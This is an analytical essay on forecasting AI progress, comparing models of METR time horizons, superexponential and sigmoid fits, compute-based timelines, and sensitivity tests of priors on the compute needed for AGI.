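Both METR and Moss assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. In their analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they converted human time into difficulty using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline had to rise or stay level as human time increased, but the data otherwise determined its shape.

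The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little extra ability to do 30-minute ones, but needs much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases in the horizon and look identical on METR's chart. The new models predicted held-out results better than METR's shared-slope version on all 12 of the paper's measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the three methods nearly agree for the strongest systems.

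Nguyen and Fithian's result matters for forecasts because the conversion from hours to difficulty could also change beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. They see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to stay on the same line. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their models don't use release dates.

Steady gains in ability would make horizons rise rapidly if difficulty levels off for tasks that take people months, but would make their growth slow down if difficulty steepens. A forecaster who extends the horizon trend to 125 years is therefore making assumptions about both how ability grows over time and how difficulty grows with task length. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes also shows that fast growth in horizons needn't last, since a flat part of the difficulty curve can be followed by a steep one.

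### Curves that level off

METR rejects S-curves for its trend because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, as it explains on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits the data just as well. They fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

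Part of the difference comes from how they measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counts the same for GPT-2, with its horizon of 2 seconds, as for a system with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On that scale a tenfold error on GPT-2 is 18 seconds and hardly counts, so the latest systems determine almost the whole curve. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR hadn't tried to minimise that quantity, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

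Later estimates were above this sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR estimated 110 minutes for o3, released that April, and about 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the curve must have been near two hours in June and its ceiling near four. METR had already posted an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though its 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, three times the ceiling. METR's own adjustments could close most of that gap. When its March review dropped the public tasks and corrected for noise in the recorded task lengths, the Opus 4.6 horizon was between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Those figures are very uncertain but still above the ceiling.

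Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which this evidence doesn't refute as directly. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model's abilities and one for the gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. In such a model, each new technology can keep the total rising while an older one levels off, so a series of S-curves can look exponential until new technologies stop arriving.

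That model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. Both forecasts were too low even before they separated. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5's horizon gives about 7 hours in July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had passed that in February. It is hard to tell from METR's data whether growth has slowed since July. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A copy of the page from early September lists no newer measurements.

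The two-part model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to people who know the field to estimate the chance of such a breakthrough. The exponential assumes instead that new advances will keep arriving often enough to hold the growth rate steady. A forecaster could put a prior directly on the rate of breakthroughs, which would at least make the disagreement explicit.

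Another way to justify a slowdown is to model what drives the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that compute and horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If g_H is the growth rate of the horizon and g_C the growth rate of compute, both on a log scale, the model reduces to

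g_H = k × g_C,

where k is a constant that they estimate from past data. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Log horizon rose roughly in line with log compute, with some levelling off at the top. If that levelling is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend, instead of two.

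The constant k can be estimated, but the model's structure depends on an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, which they say rules out a software-only feedback loop. Forethought's simulation of AI improving its own software instead holds compute fixed and allows progress to accelerate. Someone who finds both possible needs to assign a probability to each, and data from 2019 to 2025 are of little use in choosing those probabilities because AI did so little of the research in those years.

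### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. It also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its staff. Part of the model extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to the level such a coder would need, which one forecaster set at 1.5 months and another at ten years.

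Each forecaster gave about 40% to an exponential curve, with a doubling time of around 4.5 months, and about 40% to a superexponential one, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each one shortens by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α months.

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/α. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

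A computational physicist who went through the model's code wrote a long critique with this curve as a main target. The critic highlighted a test in which another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*. The most common simulated date for a superhuman coder stayed at mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. This follows from the formula. The table uses the central parameter values, counts a month as 167 working hours and leaves out the speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

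| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 17.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the forecast date by more than 13 years under the exponential, but by at most 16 months under the superexponential. In the superexponential case, the forecaster's choice of T and α already fixes the latest possible date, so the measured starting value hardly affects the forecast, even though it ought to matter a great deal.

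The choice of α therefore matters far more than the measured horizon. With a target of ten years, an α of 5% gives a wait of 4.2 years and an α of 15% gives 2.3. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. The critic thought it extraordinary that one of the most influential parameters had no uncertainty, and also objected that the starting horizon had none, despite METR's wide error bars. A later version of the model put a distribution on α.

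The forecasters had offered several arguments for superexponential growth. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. The forecasters withdrew this argument after the critic pointed out that the change makes progress look faster than it is, because older models had existed for longer before METR could date them. Another was that recent growth had been faster than the long-run trend. The critic answered that a one-off boost or a new, steeper exponential would fit this equally well as a curve in which each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last.

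The most influential argument was about skills. The forecasters thought that moving from one-week to one-year projects takes a person fewer new skills than moving from one-hour tasks to one-week projects. The critic doubted this even for people, since an amateur can get through a week's work with tutorials but a year-long project takes experience. AI systems might find long projects harder still, because there are fewer examples to learn from. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the two sides disagree about whether the difficulty curve flattens for long tasks. METR's suite stops at 30 hours, so it doesn't test week-long or year-long projects.

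Two of the forecasters replied, paying the critic a $500 bounty for finding errors and conceding that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary. They still found it more plausible than the critic's alternative. They thought the case for a superexponential curve gets stronger as tasks get longer, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They agreed that more empirical checks would be good but thought it wasn't feasible to test every factor that mattered, and they preferred to use their judgement on an important factor rather than leave it out.

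Their updated model gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They wrote that a reader who was confident that growth wasn't inherently superexponential should consider this much less likely, though still above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. So a large part of the early probability came from the assumed shape of the curve. The critic advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, rather than swapping in a better curve.

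The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model now ties the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, so a slowdown in compute delays the forecast. The doubling difficulty growth factor, the parameter that can move the Automated Coder forecast by about two decades, sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. If each doubling is easier by a constant fraction, the horizon still becomes infinite, but at a finite amount of effective compute rather than on a fixed date.

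This makes the assumption easier to see and vary, but no less influential. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, discussed the limits of METR's horizons in a note METR published in January 2026. He accepts the argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but points out that there is little data on what the difficulty factor should be.

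## Sensitivity analysis across priors

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how far its output moves. It can be as simple as changing one number or as demanding as searching every prior that a reasonable person might hold. This section compares the methods using the earlier log-uniform prior on the compute requirement for AGI, which runs from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP. If AGI has not arrived with compute up to 10^27 FLOP, this prior implies a 6.25% chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough, and a 4.4% chance that AGI will arrive in the next year if compute grows fivefold.

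### Changing one input at a time

If compute grows by 0.35 OOMs a year (a factor of about 2.2) instead of 0.7 (a factor of about 5), the chance of AGI next year halves to 2.2%. The chance that the next OOM is enough for AGI stays at 6.25%, because growth affects only how soon developers reach it.

Lowering the bottom of the range from 10^23 to 10^20 changes neither number, because the failed runs have already ruled out everything below 10^27 and the distribution above that is as flat as before. Learning this early could save a forecaster weeks of refining a lower bound that has no effect.

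The method's main weakness is that it always starts from the base case, so it misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the base case, halving growth lowers the chance of AGI within ten years by 22 percentage points, from 44% to 22%. With an upper bound of 10^35, the same change lowers it by 44 points.

Which input looks more important also depends on how much the forecaster changes each one. Reducing annual growth from fivefold to fourfold, the low end of Epoch AI's measured interval, cuts next year's chance by 14%. Lowering the upper bound from 10^43 to 10^42 raises it by 7%. With these small changes, growth looks more important than the bound, but a forecaster who considers 10^35 a reasonable bound will reach the opposite conclusion.

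Some forecasters move several inputs in the same direction at once, as Davidson did to get his range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036. This allows for interactions between inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs matter.

### Swapping the family and moving the bounds

To test the shape of a prior, the forecaster has to hold something else fixed. One option is to keep the mean and standard deviation. On a log scale, the base prior has a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 20/√12, or 5.8 OOMs. A lognormal with the same two numbers puts 10^27 at 1.04 standard deviations below the centre and 10^28 at 0.87 below. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre, the chance that the next OOM is enough is

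(Φ(−0.87) − Φ(−1.04)) / (1 − Φ(−1.04)) = (0.193 − 0.149) / 0.851 = 5.2%.

The forecaster can instead match quantiles. A lognormal with the same quartiles as the base prior also gives 5.2%, and one with the same 5th and 95th percentiles gives 5.1%. The choice of which features to match makes little difference here.

Lowering the upper bound to 10^35 has a much larger effect. Only eight OOMs remain above 10^27, so each gets 12.5%. A lognormal matched to this shorter range gives 14.6%. The table shows all the combinations, with growth at 0.7 OOMs a year unless the heading gives another rate.

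| Prior on the requirement | Next OOM | Next year | Next year, growth halved | Within ten years | Within ten years, growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10^23 to 10^43 | 6.25% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 22% |
| Lognormal matched to that range | 5.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 49% | 21% |
| Log-uniform, 10^23 to 10^35 | 12.5% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 87% | 44% |
| Lognormal matched to that range | 14.6% | 10% | 4.9% | 90% | 54% |

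The chance for next year depends most on the bound, then on growth, and least on the distribution family. Lowering the bound at least doubles that chance, while changing the family changes it by at most about a quarter.

The choice of distribution family can raise or lower a forecast, depending on the question. With the wide range, AGI is less likely next year under the lognormal prior than under the log-uniform, but more likely within ten years, because the lognormal's peak is still 6 OOMs away. A forecaster who tests only one of these outputs could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

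Lowering the bottom of the range to 10^20 did not change the forecast from the log-uniform prior, but it does change the forecast from a lognormal matched to the range. A lognormal matched to the range from 10^20 to 10^43 has a lower centre and a wider spread, and the probability it gives to the next OOM rises from 5.2% to 6.7%.

### Dividing up the variance

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a way to include interactions in the early 1990s. Give every input a distribution, run the model many times and measure the variance of the output Y. The first-order index of an input X_i is the share of that variance that X_i explains by itself:

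S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is held at one value and everything else varies. The total index adds every interaction that involves X_i:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y).

If the two indices are equal, the input acts alone. If T_i is larger, some of its influence depends on the other inputs.

In a simple application, we take next year's chance from the table and choose the bound, the growth rate and the family by separate coin tosses.

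| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 10^43 or 10^35 | 54% | 62% |
| Growth, 0.7 or 0.35 OOMs a year | 37% | 44% |
| Family, log-uniform or lognormal | under 0.1% | 2% |

The distribution family's first-order index is almost zero because its effects cancel on average. Choosing the lognormal lowers next year's chance when the bound is high and raises it when the bound is low. The total index includes this interaction with the bound, but it is still small.

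Sobol indices depend as much on the forecaster's input distributions as on the model. If the coin toss were between fourfold and fivefold growth, the growth rate's index would fall sharply. The standard formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, but in AI forecasts they often aren't. And variance is a poor measure of spread for an arrival date, because in some runs AGI never arrives.

### Making the prior stronger or weaker

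A forecaster can also keep the prior's centre and change how firmly it holds. Raise the prior to a power α before multiplying by the likelihood:

posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood.

Raising the prior to a power α sharpens it if α is above 1 and flattens it if α is below 1. Noa Kallioinen and colleagues developed this into a routine check called power-scaling, which does the same to the likelihood. If the posterior changes when the prior is scaled but hardly changes when the likelihood is scaled, the data are probably too weak to settle the question.

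Raising a bell curve to the power α divides its variance by α. For the lognormal matched to the wide range, an α of 2 reduces the standard deviation from 5.8 OOMs to 4.1 and lowers the chance for the next OOM from 5.2% to 4.3%. An α of ½ gives a chance of 5.1%. The forecast looks fairly robust by this test.

With a log-uniform prior, the result of the power-scaling test depends on whether the density is written over log FLOP or FLOP, even though the prior and data are the same. Over log FLOP, the density is constant, and a constant raised to any power is still a constant, so power-scaling has no effect. Over FLOP, the density is proportional to 1/x, and raising it to a power changes the forecast. An α of 1.1 gives the next OOM a 21% chance, and an α of 0.9 gives it 0.7%. A forecaster who ran the test on the log scale would see no sensitivity, although changing the upper bound alone can double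 the answer.

The crude likelihood is also a problem because it is always zero or one. Raising either value to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so scaling the likelihood this way can't show how much the failed runs contribute.

### Taking the range over a class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a whole class and reports the lowest and highest answers that any member gives. James Berger, a statistician who did much to develop the approach, studied classes built around a base prior that the forecaster only mostly trusts. Each member has the form

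(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q,

where q can be any distribution at all and ε is the share of probability the forecaster is willing to be wrong about.

The base prior puts 5% on the next OOM and 80% on everything above 10^27, so the chance of the next OOM, given a value above 10^27, is 5/80, or 6.25%. With ε at 10%, the base prior is scaled by 0.9, which reduces the 5% to 4.5% and the 80% to 72%. If q puts all its probability on the next OOM, the chance becomes (4.5 + 10)/(72 + 10), or 17.7%. If q puts it all higher up, the chance becomes 4.5/82, or 5.5%. Replacing a tenth of the prior could therefore almost triple the forecast but could lower it only slightly. None of the earlier tests showed this asymmetry.

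The range of probabilities for the next OOM depends on which priors the forecaster considers. With only log-uniform priors whose upper bound is between 10^35 and 10^43, the range is 6.25% to 12.5%. Allowing upper bounds as high as 10^60 lowers the bottom of the range to 3%. A forecaster could also admit every prior that passes Cotton-Barratt's rough test, under which no OOM holds more than 30% of the probability. Some of these priors put nothing on the next OOM, while others put 30% there and the rest below 10^27, where the failures have ruled it out. The range is then 0% to 100%, which shows why Cotton-Barratt's other condition, that the distribution be fairly smooth, is necessary.

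The extremes of a wide class often come from priors that nobody holds. In the 17.7% case, q puts all its probability on AGI needing between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. A narrow class excludes such priors, but choosing one requires judging which priors are reasonable.

Even this method tests only the priors. Every calculation so far assumes that the requirement is a fixed number, that a large enough run succeeds at once and that compute grows at a steady rate. If AI speeds up AI research, the last assumption is false, and the forecaster can't find the error by changing the prior on the requirement, but has to build a second model and compare the two.

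### Counting models above a compute threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports how changing a prior's family affected a forecast of the number of AI models that would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above that level, the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. The forecast projects the total compute used for AI, takes the share that goes to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

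One input is the largest model's share of each year's training compute. At most two developers can train a model that large if its share is 50%, and at most twenty can if it is 5%. The historical shares were spread fairly evenly between 10% and 50%, apart from one outlier. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, so for 2025 to 2028 they extended the lower bound to 5% and used a lognormal prior. They also ran the forecast with a uniform prior on the same bounds. The table compares this test with their others.

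| Version | Median number above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast, lognormal prior on the largest share | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Uniform prior on the largest share | 137 | 88 to 287 |
| Less weight on fast historical growth (10%, not 25%) | 150 | 88 to 268 |
| More weight on fast historical growth (50%) | 195 | 115 to 363 |
| More of all AI compute goes to training | 221 | 132 to 380 |
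| More of the training compute goes to smaller models | 359 | 205 to 637 |

Changing the family from lognormal to uniform cuts the median by 17%, a modest effect compared with the width of the interval. This change doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because it also moves the prior's centre from a share of about 16% to 27.5%. A log-uniform prior with the same bounds as the uniform would have kept the prior's median at 16%.

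The effect also varies with the threshold. A larger top share leaves less compute for other big models, but it also makes the biggest run bigger, so more of the models close to it in size exceed a high threshold. For models above 10^28 FLOP, the uniform prior raises the median count from 3 to 4.

The last row of the table matters far more. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which tends to miss smaller ones. To correct for this, they tried allocating more compute to small models, and the strongest correction more than doubled the forecast. Its median of 359 is above the main forecast's 90% interval, which covers uncertainty about the forecasting model's inputs but not about which AI models the database omits. The version in the row above is less plausible because it puts 46 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had counted 24.

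Kumar and Manning checked their model against the counts from 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained all of them. But they used the uniform prior for this check and the lognormal for the main forecast, so we can learn little from it about the choice between the two. The check also used years whose data they had already used to estimate the model's other inputs.

### The same growth forecasts in two models

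In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts predicted trends including spending on AI training and the price of computation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's numbers with the superforecasters'. This lowers the estimated chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to 20%, and moves the median date from about 2050 to 2090.

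Spending growth contributed most to the difference. Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years from 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. They also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with her 2.5. Price and spending together would add 6 orders of magnitude of compute between 2025 and 2050 at Cotra's rates, but 2.7 at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but their question was about image recognition, where progress may be easier than in AI generally. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the analysis, tried a slower rate to allow for this and found the results barely changed.

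The analysis also gives a range of 7% to 32% for 2050, which it treats as equivalent to a 90% interval. The low end uses pessimistic values for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and the high end uses optimistic values for all three, set at the 5th or 95th percentile. If the three inputs varied independently, the chance of all of them being that extreme in the same direction would be about 1 in 8,000, so the range is probably too wide for a 90% interval. However, it leaves out all uncertainty about the requirement distribution, which makes it too narrow in that respect.

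Hadshar and the institute repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. With the default inputs they used, the median date for transformative AI was 2036 (other default settings give 2029). The median moved to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts' inputs. Spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's 80% interval for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' 90% interval was 6% to 11%.

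These tests cover only the growth inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* points out that if the compute requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' slow growth is consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon. This is another interaction, since the growth rate hardly matters when the requirement is only slightly above today's largest training run.

After the tournament, the institute asked the forecasters directly about transformative AI, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The superforecasters' median answer for 2070 was 3.75%. With the superforecasters' own inputs, Cotra's model gave about 35% for that year and the Direct Approach gave 53%. Much of the gap between the two models must come from the requirement and the structure, which the tournament questions didn't cover. The far larger gap between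 both models and the direct answer suggests that the superforecasters would have rejected some of the assumptions the models share.

A sensitivity test doesn't establish which inputs are right. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already higher. The 2065 date therefore shows how much spending growth matters to the model, but is weak evidence for a late arrival.

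### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's later model, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), shows how much the structure can matter. It estimates the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated that the second would take about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than the first, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He then calculated how fast developers would cross that gap.

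In a simple model that ignores AI's own contribution to research, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and crossing the gap takes 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail, with extra bottlenecks, lengthens the crossing to 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the economy shortens it to 5 years. All three figures use Davidson's best guess for the gap, so the differences come from the model.

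Davidson then drew the inputs from distributions, and the median fell to about 3 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. Much of this fall comes from an interaction between the requirement for AGI and the size of the gap. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's training runs to AGI, so samples with a low requirement must also have a small gap. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. A low requirement also speeds up the crossing, because developers can quickly increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run until it reaches a limit, and they will be further from that limit when the crossing starts. Davidson estimates that shrinking the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 cuts the crossing time from about 8 years to 2 or 3.

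Epoch AI wrote the code for the simulation. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples and an analysis of parameter importance, which it calls "a superficial sensitivity analysis". That description is fair, because any ranking that considers each parameter separately will miss the link between the requirement and the gap. Sobol's standard indices also assume that parameters are independent.

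Davidson's model also gives the clearest comparison of different model structures under the same prior. It uses Cotra's distribution over the compute requirement, but its median date for AGI is 2043 rather than Cotra's 2053. The ten-year difference comes from higher limits on spending, faster progress once AI helps with research, and the possibility of running AI on enormous amounts of compute to finish the automation sooner. For comparison, Davidson estimated that if algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years instead of every 2.5, AGI would arrive two to five years earlier.

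### Fitting curves to survey answers

In expert surveys, analysts apply a distribution family after people have answered. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks each respondent for a few points on a forecast, such as the chance of human-level AI within a given number of years. It then fits a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve for positive quantities, to each person's answers and averages the curves.

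Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 22% within 20 and 50% within 50. Gamma, lognormal and Weibull distributions can each match these answers to within about one percentage point. The three are similar up to year 50 because they are fitted to answers covering that period. But the Weibull reaches 90% after about 140 years, the gamma after about 147 and the lognormal after about 250.

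The choice of distribution family therefore hardly affects a median within the range the questions cover, but it can add a century to a date beyond that range. Asking respondents directly for the year by which they are 90% confident would remove most of this effect.

### When the data take over

The choice of prior matters much less when a forecaster can watch the outcome many times. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried to predict how often an AI system would succeed on a new benchmark. They started with a beta prior on the success rate and updated it on up to 31 observed results. With a prior mean of m and a weight of κ virtual observations, the prediction after s successes in n trials is

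(κm + s) / (κ + n).

They replayed the same 632 sequences of results with different priors and measured the forecasts by Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Prior mean | Weight of the prior, κ | Score after 31 results | Score averaged over all stages |
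|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.232 |
| Fitted to earlier benchmarks | 2 | 0.174 | 0.200 |
| Fitted to earlier benchmarks | 32 | 0.192 | 0.229 |

After 31 results, a forecaster who initially expected a 10% success rate predicts almost as well as one who expected 50%. With κ = 2, the prior has 2/33 of the weight by then, so moving its mean from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the prediction by less than 5 percentage points. The prior that Ergun and colleagues fitted to nearly 18 million earlier responses did no better than starting at 50%.

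The prior still matters early on, as the last column shows, and a strong prior matters for longer. With κ = 32, the prior has just over half the weight (32/63) after 31 results.

Davidson's calendar-year forecast uses the same formula with a much heavier prior, equivalent to 300 virtual observations. After 69 years of failure, the prior still has 81% of the weight, and real years would not outnumber the virtual ones until the 2250s.

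More failures can increase disagreement between forecasters about the compute requirement. After failures up to 10^27 FLOP, the log-uniform prior with an upper bound of 10^43 gives a 6.25% chance that the next OOM will be enough, and the one with an upper bound of 10^35 gives 12.5%. After failures up to 10^34 FLOP, those chances would be 11% and 100%. A failed training run only rules out low values of the requirement, unlike the 31 benchmark results, which are evidence about the success rate itself.

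## Separating evidence from judgement

A forecast date combines observations with the forecaster's opinions, and a reader can't tell from the date alone how much each contributed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". A reader can also work out which inputs are guesses and how much the forecast depends on them.

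### Labelling the inputs

Four labels cover most inputs. An input is *measured* if someone observed it, and *extrapolated* if the forecaster continued a measured trend past the last observation. It is *elicited* if it comes from asking people for estimates, and *stipulated* if the forecaster chose it.

A small model shows how the labels work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision, forecasts the Automated Coder from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, uplift minus one doubles every T months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait in months is

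T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, set u at 2, T at 5 months and U at 20, which gives a wait of 21 months. The table keeps his T and U and changes only the source for today's uplift.

| Source for today's uplift | Label | Uplift | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR study, low end | Measured | 1.04 | 44 months |
| METR study, high end | Measured | 1.2 | 33 months |
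| Kokotajlo's median | Stipulated | 2 | 21 months |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | Elicited | 4 | 13 months |

METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate. Kokotajlo's value lies between the two, which is reasonable. But a reader who saw only the number 2 wouldn't know that using the measured values would delay the date by one to two years.

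The doubling time is a survey trend adjusted by judgement. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The final uplift of 20 is an assumption, but it matters less. Replacing it with 32, the figure from the group's full model, would add less than four months.

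The exponential form also needs a label, which here is "stipulated". It also helps to know whether forecasters saw the results before choosing their inputs. The August update says the forecasters tried not to, but that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had seen the simple model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

### What the data changed

The forecaster can then compare the prior with the posterior for each input. Suppose the prior on the doubling time of METR's time horizons is a bell curve centred on 7 months with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the data point to 4.3 months with a standard error of 0.4. The posterior is centred on about 4.5 months with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the data determine it almost entirely.

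The same forecaster also needs a prior on the time horizon an Automated Coder requires. Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so the posterior stays close to the prior, as it did for the singularity date. If a forecast depends heavily on an input like this, a large dataset elsewhere in the model shouldn't give a reader much confidence in the forecast.

Forecasters can also report the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Suppose a new model comes out six months after the previous leader, with a horizon 2.8 times as long. That is 1.5 doublings, which is what a four-month doubling time predicts, while a 5.5-month doubling time predicts 1.1. If the 95% interval around the measured 2.8 is a factor of two either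 way, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4 in favour of four months. A forecaster who gave the four-month hypothesis 50% moves to 58%, and one who gave it 20% moves to 26%. They still disagree about the hypothesis, but they can agree on the likelihood ratio, and a third person can apply it to a different prior.

A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on priors only when both hypotheses make definite predictions. If the alternative to four months is "something slower", split evenly between 5.5 and 11 months, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.3 on the same data. The even split is a prior, so a forecaster who reports the ratio should report the split too.

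### The revision of April 2026

When forecasters revise a date, they can show why it moved by running the model twice more, once with only the data changed and once with only the judgements changed. This would be useful for the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

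The update lists these changes but doesn't report how far each one moved the date. The table illustrates such a breakdown with a plain exponential. The starting point is METR's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and a year is 2,000 working hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (old) | 3 years (old) | 67.8 months |
| 4 months (new) | 3 years (old) | 49.3 months |
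| 5.5 months (old) | 1 year (new) | 59.1 months |
| 4 months (new) | 1 year (new) | 43.0 months |

The faster doubling time alone brings the date forward by 18.5 months, and the lower requirement alone by 8.7. Together they bring it forward by 24.8 months, less than the sum of 27.2, because skipping a doubling saves less time when doublings are faster. A fair breakdown therefore reports the effect of each change alone and the overlap between them.

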